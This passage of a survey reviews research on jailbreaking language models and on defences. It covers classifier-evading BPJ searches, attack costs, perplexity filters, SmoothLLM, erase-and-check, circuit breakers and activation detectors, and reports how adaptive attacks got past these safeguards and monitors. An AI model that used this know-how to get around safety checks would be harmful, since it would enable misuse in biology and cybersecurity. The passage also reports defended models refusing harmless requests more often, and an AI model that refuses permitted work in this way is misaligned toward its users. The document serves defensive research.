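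Against Anthropic's system, the attack alone raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and additional prompting raised it to 68%. Taking the best of 50 tries per question gave 80.4% for Anthropic's system and 94.3% for GPT-5. The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a single try.

Several other limitations make BPJ less practical than its price suggests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. BPJ also defeats only the classifier, so the team used a simple jailbreak that people had already found to get past the model's own refusals.

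The accounts they used were exempt from bans, which may matter most. Suppose a classifier blocks half of 660,000 queries and the company closes any account after 100 blocks. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, and obtaining them could cost much more than $330. A company can also look for the many similar queries that such a search produces. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against BPJ since the institute told them about it.

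### Giving out less information

Companies can hinder such searches by returning less information with each reply. Many offer their models through an API, an interface that other programs can use, and some APIs have returned token probabilities along with the text. Developers use these probabilities to judge how confident a model is, but an attacker can use them to measure progress even while the model still refuses.

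Limiting access to token probabilities protects a company's intellectual property as well as making some jailbreaks harder. In March 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed that it could reconstruct part of a commercial model's weights from the probabilities its API returned. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

Withholding scores blocks a whole group of attacks, including Andriushchenko's method, which depends on them. A classifier that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" also withholds the wording of refusals, which attacks such as PAIR use to improve their prompts. The UK AI Security Institute says this stops most earlier attack algorithms.

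Withholding token probabilities does nothing against transferred attacks, and little against attackers who can switch to another method. The Claude models of 2024 did not return token probabilities, but Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke them by other means.

The restriction also cannot go below one bit. A service has to either answer a request or not, and the user can see which. How much an attacker learns from this depends on p, the share of queries that the service blocks. The average information per query, in bits, is

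H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the service blocks half of the queries, each outcome carries one bit of information. If it blocks 999 of every 1,000, the average is only about 0.011 bits, which is why a strict classifier is hard to attack this way. Even at that rate, 660,000 queries would carry up to 7,500 bits, about as much as 900 characters of plain text. Much of this information may be useless to the attacker, but withholding scores only slows the search and does not rule it out.

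A defender could make the remaining bit less reliable by adding random errors, though Davies and colleagues did not test BPJ against classifiers whose decisions vary a lot. The damage to the service seems to outweigh the protection. If a classifier reversed 10% of its decisions at random, each decision could still carry up to 0.53 bits, so in principle the attacker would need only about twice as many queries. The service would also block a tenth of the harmless requests it now allows and let through a tenth of the harmful ones it now blocks.

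### Expert time

While automated attacks came to need less information, the best-defended models became harder for people to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two biological misuse tests on models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model in 10 minutes by applying a publicly known weakness. For the second, the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Attacks also succeeded against every other system the institute had tested.

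Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI did not present them as typical. It found that some equally recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even on a well-defended model, jailbreaks for requests outside biology often took much less time. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards.

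Newer figures do not show the time needed to develop a jailbreak still rising. The Decoder reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute tested the next model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. The testers could see the exact policy wording, the classifiers' live decisions and the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. A real attacker would have none of this information and would presumably need longer. These results concern cybersecurity, so they cannot show whether biological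 safeguards have kept improving.

OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported, though the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The company had also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test at first, and on none after further fixes. Experts with inside information found jailbreaks within hours that the automated search had missed or the fixes had not blocked.

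In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3% of those about high-risk biology, up from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.5% of those about cybersecurity, up from 59.0%. Like results on old suffixes, these figures are weak evidence of how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

### The price of a universal jailbreak in 2026

The nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to estimate the cost of searching for attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,000 random attacks in June and July 2026, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement,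 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Skill made a big difference on the weaker models. One expert raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tailoring the attacks to either model. With FAR.AI's toolkit, an attacker with no such experience could still find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for the price of a restaurant meal, not counting the cost of building the toolkit.

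The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, for example, a true success rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, because at 0.3% there would be only a 5% chance of all of them failing. A search would therefore probably need hundreds of tries or more, and each try costs money. This reasoning applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, including BPJ, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much.

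Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that exclusion matters. The model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported the UK institute's repeated success against its safeguards. The institute's inside access explains some of the difference, but its testers could also learn from each failure. A price of over $14,000 is useful for comparing models under the same test, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined expert would have to spend.

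### Less knowledge, more effort

Attacks can come to require less knowledge of the target while taking more effort. Better methods let attackers work with less information, but stronger defences make successful attacks harder to find, whatever the method. Some of the extra effort also arises because attacks that need less access take more queries.

The effort also falls on different people. Suppose it takes $60,000 of expert time to develop an attack and $330 to run it against one system. The first use costs $60,330. If the inventor shares working software and people run it 100 times, the average cost per run falls to $930, and someone who only runs it pays $330. Expert time to a first jailbreak therefore measures how long a defence is likely to last before someone breaks it, but it is a much weaker measure of the protection that remains once the method has been shared.

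If a company blocks one string that BPJ produced, an attacker with the software can search for another at roughly the original running cost. The company has to stop the method itself to force the attacker to develop a new one. The UK institute left some details of BPJ out of its publication and released no code, so anyone trying to copy it has to do more of the development work themselves.

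## Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM

Within three months of the suffix attack of July 2023, four groups of researchers had published simple defences against it. They relied on three features that the suffixes shared: the suffixes were gibberish, stopped working after small changes, and came at the end of the request. The defences did not require knowing how an attacker had made a suffix, but they were only partly attack-agnostic, because a jailbreak written in ordinary language may have none of these features. The models in the early tests are now obsolete, but researchers were still testing the defences in 2026.

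### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it. A search algorithm picks the tokens of a suffix for their effect on the target, so they rarely follow from one another.

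Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of suffixes with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and found that nearly 90% were above 1,000. A filter can therefore block many suffixes by rejecting any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. It cannot block a fluent role-play scenario, because the scenario is about as predictable to GPT-2 as any other story.

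In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a standard test set, so that only the attacker's additions would trigger it. On each of five small open models, at most 1% of the suffix attacks got past the filter.

They also tested a windowed filter, which scores each stretch of ten tokens separately. This helps because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has one of 1,000. The suffix raises the overall perplexity to about 141 when attached to a 20-token request, but to only about 30 when attached to 180 tokens of ordinary text.

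The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a worst case of 16%. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks. Alon and Kamfonas also got too many false positives, and added a second classifier that also considered the prompt's length.

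A single typo can cause a false positive. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the perplexity of "This film is good" under GPT-2 rises from about 137 to 1,045 when the last word is misspelled as "goodd". The sentence is very short, which exaggerates the effect.

Jain and colleagues then tried an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for suffixes with low perplexity. At the original suffix length, almost all of these passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. In the most successful version, 52% of the attacks worked on the model and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% did both. The researchers attributed the attacker's limited success to the weak search methods of the time, and left open whether better methods would be found.

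Better attacks followed, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that many already tried to keep perplexity low. It also points out that perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the scoring model has to choose a new threshold.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe a successor designed for suffixes that read naturally. Their detector tracks how uncertain the model is at each token and uses the service's own fixed instructions to establish what is normal. It then keeps a running total,

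Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is positive if the uncertainty at token t is clearly above normal and negative otherwise. A typing error adds to the total once, and the next few ordinary words bring it back to zero. A suffix keeps adding to it until it crosses the alarm threshold. The method still needs a point in the prompt where the text changes character, and a scenario that one person wrote from beginning to end may not have one.

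### How SmoothLLM works

A perplexity filter looks for strange text. SmoothLLM tries to break the attack instead, using the fact that a suffix often stops working when someone alters a few of its characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. The defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually between two and 20.
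2. In each copy, choose q% of the characters at random and replace them with random ones. (Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous stretch.) The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defence does not know where a suffix might be.
3. Run the model on every copy and have a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the others.

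When the judge labels most copies of a prompt as jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken responses. In the suffix experiments, the judge was only a list of refusal phrases, so the vote was between answering and refusing. If SmoothLLM had refused whenever most copies received an answer, it would have refused every harmless request as well.

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter on a common set of harmful requests, using ten copies and changing 5% of the characters. The attacks were suffixes and PAIR, in which a language model writes fluent prompts. The attack success rates were:

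| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| Suffixes | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Suffixes | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM was no better against suffixes than the perplexity filter, which needs much less computation. It did better against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded on almost half of the requests to Vicuna and a quarter of those to GPT-4. Some of the other results probably overstate how well SmoothLLM works, because the researchers tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best.

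The SmoothLLM paper also tested an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than an ordinary one. SmoothLLM's random character changes give no usable gradient, so the researchers optimised suffixes against an approximation of the defence and hoped they would transfer to the real one. That is a fairly weak test, and adaptive attackers did much better in a 2025 test of other defences.

### What SmoothLLM costs

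With ten copies of a prompt, SmoothLLM needs ten times as many model queries. The delay grows more slowly than the number of queries, presumably because the copies can run in parallel. A prompt to Vicuna took about 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, since making one suffix took about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes. But the attacker can reuse the suffix, while the service runs extra copies of every message, including harmless ones. At nine extra queries per message, the service has used more queries than the attacker after about 28,000 messages.

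The random changes also make the model less accurate on ordinary questions. With ten copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 62.1%. Guessing would score 50% because each question has two possible answers, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, its score fell from 33.8% to 23.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Robey and colleagues call the loss "small, though non-negligible", which seems to understate it. Overwriting one continuous stretch of characters reduced the PIQA score less, to 70.3% with 20 copies.

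The SmoothLLM paper proposes a variant that returns the model's answer to the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. The variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test and reportedly resisted attacks about as well as the standard version. The second result is puzzling because, when the altered copies defeat an attack, the published rule would return the model's answer to the original attack prompt, so the description may be missing a step.

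### The guarantee and its assumption

SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy defeats the attack. The copies are altered independently, so the probability that at least half of the N copies defeat it is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the same calculation as for the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. With 11 copies, the defence needs at least six to defeat the attack:

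| Chance that one copy defeats the attack (α) | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Voting over more altered copies of a prompt strengthens the defence if the alterations usually disrupt the attack. If the attack usually survives them, adding copies makes it more likely to succeed.

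To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The value of α is then the probability that enough of the random changes land in the suffix. For Llama 2, the average prompt in their tests had 168 characters, of which about 96 were the suffix. Replacing 5% of the prompt means replacing eight characters, and 10% means 16. With their alphabet of 100 characters, this gives:

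| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | α with 5% replaced | Majority of 11 | α with 10% replaced | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

(The published formula for α counts the ways of choosing i characters from the suffix as C(M, i), where M is the number of characters replaced. It should use the length of the suffix in place of M, as these figures do.)

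At 5%, the guaranteed protection falls from near certainty to almost nothing as k rises from 2 to 8. An operator can compensate by changing more characters, but this makes the service still worse for harmless users, and the operator would need to know k for attacks that nobody has made yet. An attacker who learns to make suffixes that survive more changes can make the defence useless even though the theorem still holds.

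Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), argue that the strict version of this assumption rarely holds in practice. They replace it with a probabilistic version that allows for attacks that sometimes survive k changes. They then use measured success rates to calculate a lower bound on the protection. Their framework covers both suffix attacks and PAIR.

If 30% of attacks survive even when enough characters change, then in the table's case where α is 0.79, the chance that one copy defeats the attack falls to about 0.56, and the chance that a majority of 11 copies does so falls from 0.99 to about 0.65. The new certificate accounts for such attacks, but it depends on data from known attacks, so it is less attack-agnostic than the original guarantee appeared to be.

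### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence with a firmer guarantee. It runs a safety classifier on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks again after each removal. If the classifier labels any version harmful, it blocks the prompt.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so the defence blocks the prompt whenever the classifier flags that request on its own. This holds for every suffix up to that length, however it was produced. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the guaranteed detection rate by testing the classifier on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller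 model they had trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from only 120 requests, all from the same collection as the training examples.

The guarantee is worth having because the classifier alone was easy to fool. Adding 20-token suffixes designed to fool the DistilBERT classifier got every harmful request past it. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions restored detection to above 90% in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but without a guarantee.

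Blocking a prompt if the classifier flags even one version of it also gives a stronger guarantee than a majority vote would. The original request appears only once among the shortened versions, and the attacker may be able to make the classifier mislabel many of the others. Kumar and colleagues showed that, even in the best case, a majority vote could guarantee protection only against suffixes of up to d/2 tokens.

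Each additional check also raises the risk of blocking a harmless prompt. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 10% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and at least 97% of harmless prompts passed when the defence erased up to 30 tokens. But these prompts were simple questions written by ChatGPT, averaging about 14 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long documents or legitimate questions on dangerous subjects.

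The number of checks also rises very quickly if the attacker can put the extra text elsewhere. For a 40-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens, a full guarantee requires:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tested the defence against tokens scattered through the prompt using their short harmless prompts and up to six erasures, which took 28 seconds per prompt. The certificate also covers only added text. If an attacker rewrites the request as a story, the defence cannot recover the original by removing text.

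### The August 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested what happens when attacks lack the features these defences rely on. They collected 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts from more than 40 sources, most of them fluent role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were not tailored to any defence, so this test was easier on the defences than an adaptive evaluation would be.

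The audit also covered three other defences. Semantic smoothing, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), paraphrases or summarises each copy of the prompt instead of changing characters as SmoothLLM does. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words and asks the model to fill the gaps. The third defence is a monitor that checks the conversation so far after every turn.

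| Defence | What it assumes about attacks | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| Perplexity filter | They contain improbable text | 11.53% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing characters breaks them | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | They are a removable block at the end | 13.16% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks them | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding and restoring words breaks them | 10.66% |
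| Conversation monitor | Their turns look increasingly harmful | 42.10%, on multi-turn attacks |

None of the five single-prompt defences gave consistent protection. The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 trials, at any of five thresholds, as one would expect with fluent text. Alon and Kamfonas had warned that their method did not work on prompts written by people. Semantic smoothing has a more basic problem with these attacks, since a paraphrase that preserves the meaning of a role-play scenario also preserves the attack.

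The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. A defence could not improve on the first four, so only the results for Phi-4 and Granite can show whether defences help. Self-denoised smoothing halved the share of prompts that Granite answered, to 28%, but raised Phi-4's share to 36%.

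Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. This is possible, since random typing errors might disguise a request the model would otherwise refuse, but the evidence is thin. Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity detector that never fired and so could not have made the model answer more requests. At least some of the differences are therefore probably noise. The Phi-4 result has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest rise among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for this.

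The erase-and-check result is also hard to interpret. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt did not change the success rate, which supports the view that these attacks have no removable part. But the audit counts 91 cases as missed jailbreaks even though every shortened version was unsafe. If the classifier labelled those versions unsafe, Kumar and colleagues' published rule would have blocked all 91.

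The monitor's 42.10% is not comparable with the other rates, because it comes from attacks that spread a request over four turns, and the audit did not run those attacks without the monitor. Its detection rate is more informative. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful jailbreaks, and in 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak occurred. Its inventors had reported 93% success on their own benchmark, but had not specified how to combine the evidence from successive turns, so Pratap and colleagues used a running total like the one in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector. The total stayed low because each turn looked harmless by itself. Another method might do better.

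The multi-turn attacks also showed that a model's refusal of single prompts is a poor guide to its wider safety. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but these attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with it.

In *JailbreakRadar*, an earlier comparison of 17 attacks against eight defences, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that defences have most trouble with natural, varied prompts. One classifier, PromptGuard, reduced the success rate of Andriushchenko's score-based attack to 0%, which they attribute to how similar that attack's prompts are to one another. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, which write new prompts for each request, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place. Pratap and colleagues recommend that future defences examine what the user is trying to obtain, since the wording of a fluent attack may not look suspicious.

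## Circuit breakers and detectors that read a model's activations

An attacker can phrase a forbidden request in many ways, but the answers vary much less. Working instructions for making a particular poison have to contain roughly the same information whatever prompt produced them. Some researchers therefore try to interrupt the harmful answer while the model is forming it, instead of trying to recognise attacks by their wording.

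Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that a model's activations stop being useful once it starts a harmful answer. They call the method attack-agnostic because the activations behind a harmful answer should not depend on which attack led to it, though they used known attacks to choose some settings. The developer still has to supply examples of the outputs to prevent. When the researchers trained models on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category and weaker in categories that resembled it less. The method relies on fewer assumptions about attacks than a suffix filter does, but on more assumptions about which outputs are harmful.

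### Two training sets and two losses

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material. For a model that already refuses well, such as Llama 3, the researchers removed the harmful requests from this set and kept only the answers, so that training would target the harmful content without affecting the refusals. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals.

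A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Here the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model in training. For a text from the circuit breaker set, let h be the activation in the original model and h′ the activation in the new one. The rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Taking the maximum with 0 means that pushing the new activation beyond a right angle does not reduce the loss further.

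For a text from the retain set, let g and g′ be the original and new activations. The retain loss is the distance between them:

L_r = ‖g − g′‖.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two,

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r,

where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant that sets the overall scale. At the start, all the weight is on moving the harmful activations. By the last step, the two losses have equal weight.

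Suppose a harmful text has the activation (3, 4) in the original model. If the new activation is (4, 3), the cosine similarity between the two is 24/25, so the rerouting loss is 0.96. If the new activation is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The later layers then receive an activation quite unlike those they normally turn into a harmful answer, and the output often becomes gibberish. A harmless text that moved from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would have a retain loss of about 7.1, so training discourages this change for harmless texts.

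The researchers applied these losses at layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 and trained only a small number of added weights. When they gave the new model the opening of a harmful answer, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's at layer 10 and beyond, before it had generated any text.

### The original results and a white-box retest

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with attacks that the training had not included. For comparison, they also tested a Mistral model whose developers had trained it to resist adversarial suffixes. The attack success rates were:

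| Attack | Mistral | Mistral trained against suffixes | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
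| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The comparison with the suffix-trained model is the best evidence for changing what the training targets. That model resisted suffixes slightly better than the model with circuit breakers did, but PAIR still succeeded against it on 60% of requests. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of every kind of attack, though PAIR's fluent prompts remained the most successful of the attacks that use only text.

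The models' scores on a test of conversation hardly changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. But in a test based on real users' prompts, needless refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. These are large increases for a defence that Zou and colleagues describe as having almost no downside.

The embedding attack in the table needs the model's weights. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker adjusts these numbers directly instead of searching for words that produce them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated this test with a better-tuned attack. Its success rate was 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3, and 100% on both when they generated 20 answers to each request. The same attack reached 100% on three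 models without circuit breakers.

Both teams call this kind of access unrealistically strong for a closed model, and the original researchers helped with the retest. The result matters more for open-weight models, whose users can do this at home. It also counts against the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The ability was evidently still there, and the training had made it harder to reach. (The 2025 test of twelve defences attacked circuit breakers again, with text alone.)

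### Human attackers over several turns

Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* tested defences over several turns. Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window, without access to the models' internals or token probabilities. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per person. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an automated judge both confirmed it.

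The team tested circuit breakers and three other defences. Latent adversarial training makes a model resist disturbances to its activations. DERTA trains a model to stop and refuse, even partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet, a closed model from the security company Gray Swan, combines circuit breakers with related methods. In the automated column, a request counts as jailbroken if any of six attacks succeeded.

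| Defence | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' own tests |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. The team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material.

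The 43-percentage-point gap for circuit breakers reflects more than human skill. The human attackers had several turns, while each automated attack had one, and their time cost far more than the computation. The Cygnet figures are even less comparable, because its developers may have run the automated tests with different standing instructions. Li and colleagues did not have people attack the undefended Llama 3, so it is unclear how much any of the defences protected against human attackers. One red-teamer found the model with latent adversarial training only marginally harder to break than the ordinary one.

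Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks, but human attackers broke it more often. A developer who chose between the two based on automated results would probably have picked the one that was weaker against human attackers.

The red-teamers also reported problems with using the models. With circuit breakers, one burst of gibberish made the rest of the conversation useless, and Cygnet refused to discuss some harmless subjects. One red-teamer would not have wanted to use any of the models because they were "TOO safe". These are only the impressions of people who spent their time asking for harmful things, but they suggest that a standard conversation test can miss much of how a defence makes a model worse to use.

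### Detectors before and after adaptation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues tested a simple probe that checked the activations at every token of the answer and stopped the model if any looked harmful. On Llama 3, the probe reduced the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. They noted that the probe faced an easier test because none of the attackers knew about it.

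Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, built a detector on the idea that a jailbreak does two things inside a model. The model still registers that the request is harmful, but something else in the prompt makes it comply. They looked for a direction in the activations for each. The "toxic" direction v_t captures the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, much like the refusal direction. The "jailbreak" direction v_j captures the main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. For a new prompt, JBShield calculates

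s_t = cos(a − b, v_t) and s_j = cos(a′ − m, v_j),

where a and a′ are the prompt's activations at two chosen layers, b is the average activation for harmless prompts at the first layer, m is the average for plain harmful prompts at the second, and cos is the cosine similarity. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. JBShield then adds some of the toxic direction to the model's activations and subtracts some of the jailbreak direction, so that the model itself declines in a way that fits the request.

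Across five open models and nine kinds of attack, JBShield detected 95% of jailbreaks on average and reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The detection rate and the published F1 score of 0.94, which combines detection rate with precision, imply that it flagged roughly 7% of harmless prompts. It did much worse on harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text. On two of the five models, JBShield wrongly detected the toxic direction in about 81% of these requests.

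JBShield is also not fully attack-agnostic, because it needs 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak to set its directions and thresholds. It often detected kinds it had not been calibrated on, but when Zhang, Zhai and colleagues calibrated it on other attacks and tested it on Puzzler, its F1 score fell below 0.2.

The JBShield team also tried an adaptive attack and reported no successes on Llama 3. They did not describe the test in enough detail for Derya and Sunar (2026) to repeat it, so *Revisiting JBShield* uses a new one, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and everything about the detector. In the strongest of five main settings, 53.4% of the suffixes the attack produced both escaped detection and obtained a harmful answer. The search produced a suffix for only 88 of the 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100. With JBShield's adjustment of the activations included,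 30.7% of the suffixes succeeded. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples did not reliably help, and the success rate against detection alone ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) found the same weakness in other detectors. They designed a separate adaptive attack for each of four, again with full knowledge of the model and the defence. HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusal. SaP checks whether activations lie within a region it has learned to treat as safe, and HSF runs a small classifier on the last layer. GradSafe uses the model's gradients instead. The table shows the four detectors' results on Llama 2 7B, with JBShield's on Llama 3 8B for comparison.

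| Detector | Ordinary suffixes detected | Adapted suffixes detected | Adapted attack escapes detection and gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 98% | About 0% | 53.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |

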